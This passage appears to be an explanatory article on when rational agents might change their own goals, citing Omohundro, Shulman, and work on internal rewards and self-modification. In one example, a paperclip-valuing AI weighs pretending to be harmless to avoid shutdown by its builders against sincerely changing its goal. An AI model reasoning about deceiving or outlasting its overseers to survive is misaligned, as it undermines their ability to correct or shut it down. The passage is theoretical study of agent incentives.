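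### When a new goal serves the old one

The proof assumes that what happens in the world depends on what the agent does and not on which goal or policy it has. This assumption is reasonable for a chess program but fails when a goal defeats itself, because the forest's owners react to the government's goal before the government has protected any trees, and an insomniac's body reacts to the effort to sleep.

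To allow for this, let W(g′) be the value, judged by the agent's present goal g, of everything that would happen if it held the goal g′ instead. The agent should change its goal if

W(g′) − W(g) > the cost of changing

An agent can therefore have a good reason, by a goal's own standard, to abandon that goal. The agent only has to foresee what would happen under each goal and be able to change its goal.

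Omohundro mentions three exceptions to goal preservation. Two involve odd utility functions, one that refers to its own stored value and one so large that deleting unused parts saves valuable memory. The third, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns threats. For example, a rival might be able to take 10 units from an agent. If the agent retaliated, the rival would lose 15 units and the agent would lose another 4. After the theft, retaliation only adds to the agent's losses, so an agent with its original goal won't retaliate, and a rival who knows this will steal. If the agent visibly changes its goal so that it values revenge at more than 4 units, a sensible rival won't steal.

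Judged by the original goal, the change saves 10 units if it deters the rival. If the rival attacks anyway, the agent loses 14 units instead of 10. The change is worthwhile if the chance of an attack after it is below 10/14, or about 71%. It can deter the rival only if the rival sees the agent's new taste for revenge and believes it is real.

The same logic can permanently remove the original goal. For example, an AI might value only paperclips, while the people who built it will shut it down unless they are convinced it is harmless. If it keeps its goal and pretends to be harmless, it has a 5% chance of surviving to make 1,000 tonnes of paperclips, an expected 50 tonnes. If it sincerely adopts a goal that puts people first and paperclips second, it has a 90% chance of surviving to make 100 tonnes, an expected 90 tonnes. Changing therefore serves its original goal better. It may later become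 powerful enough to make the full 1,000 tonnes at people's expense, but it will no longer want to because it now puts people first.

Agents with limited foresight have a more ordinary reason to use a different goal. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that a limited agent can serve its designer's goal better when it is guided by a different, well-chosen reward. In the ten-round choice between an open and a hidden way of running a policy, the planner that looked only one round ahead always chose the hidden way, for an expected total of 30. If it gets a bonus of 2 the first time it finds out whether the policy works, it starts with the open way and then follows the best plan. Its expected total, not counting the bonus, rises to 51.5.

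A badly chosen bonus makes the planner do worse. If it gets 7 for every look, it will keep running a failed policy openly, because −6 + 7 is more than zero, and its expected total, not counting the bonus, falls to 20. The planner can't detect this because it counts the bonus, but the designer can, by counting only the original payoffs. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjust the internal reward during the agent's lifetime, so that the agent's experience can improve the working goal while the designer's goal stays fixed.

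Agents with limited rationality are at greater risk of losing their original goal when they modify themselves. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) concludes that imperfect optimisation can make an agent's alignment with that goal deteriorate exponentially through self-modification, but that imperfect knowledge does not have this effect.

Discounting is one way this can happen. Suppose an agent earns up to 1 unit per step, values each later step at 0.9 times the one before, and accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best. It can then accept a loss that begins t steps from now and is as large as 0.1/0.9ᵗ, measured at that time. This limit is about 0.29 at 10 steps, and by 44 steps it exceeds 10, the discounted total of everything the agent could still earn. An agent that kept its original goal and reconsidered its plan at every step would reject such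 a loss as it drew near, but one that has already replaced itself with a successor that doesn't mind the loss will not.
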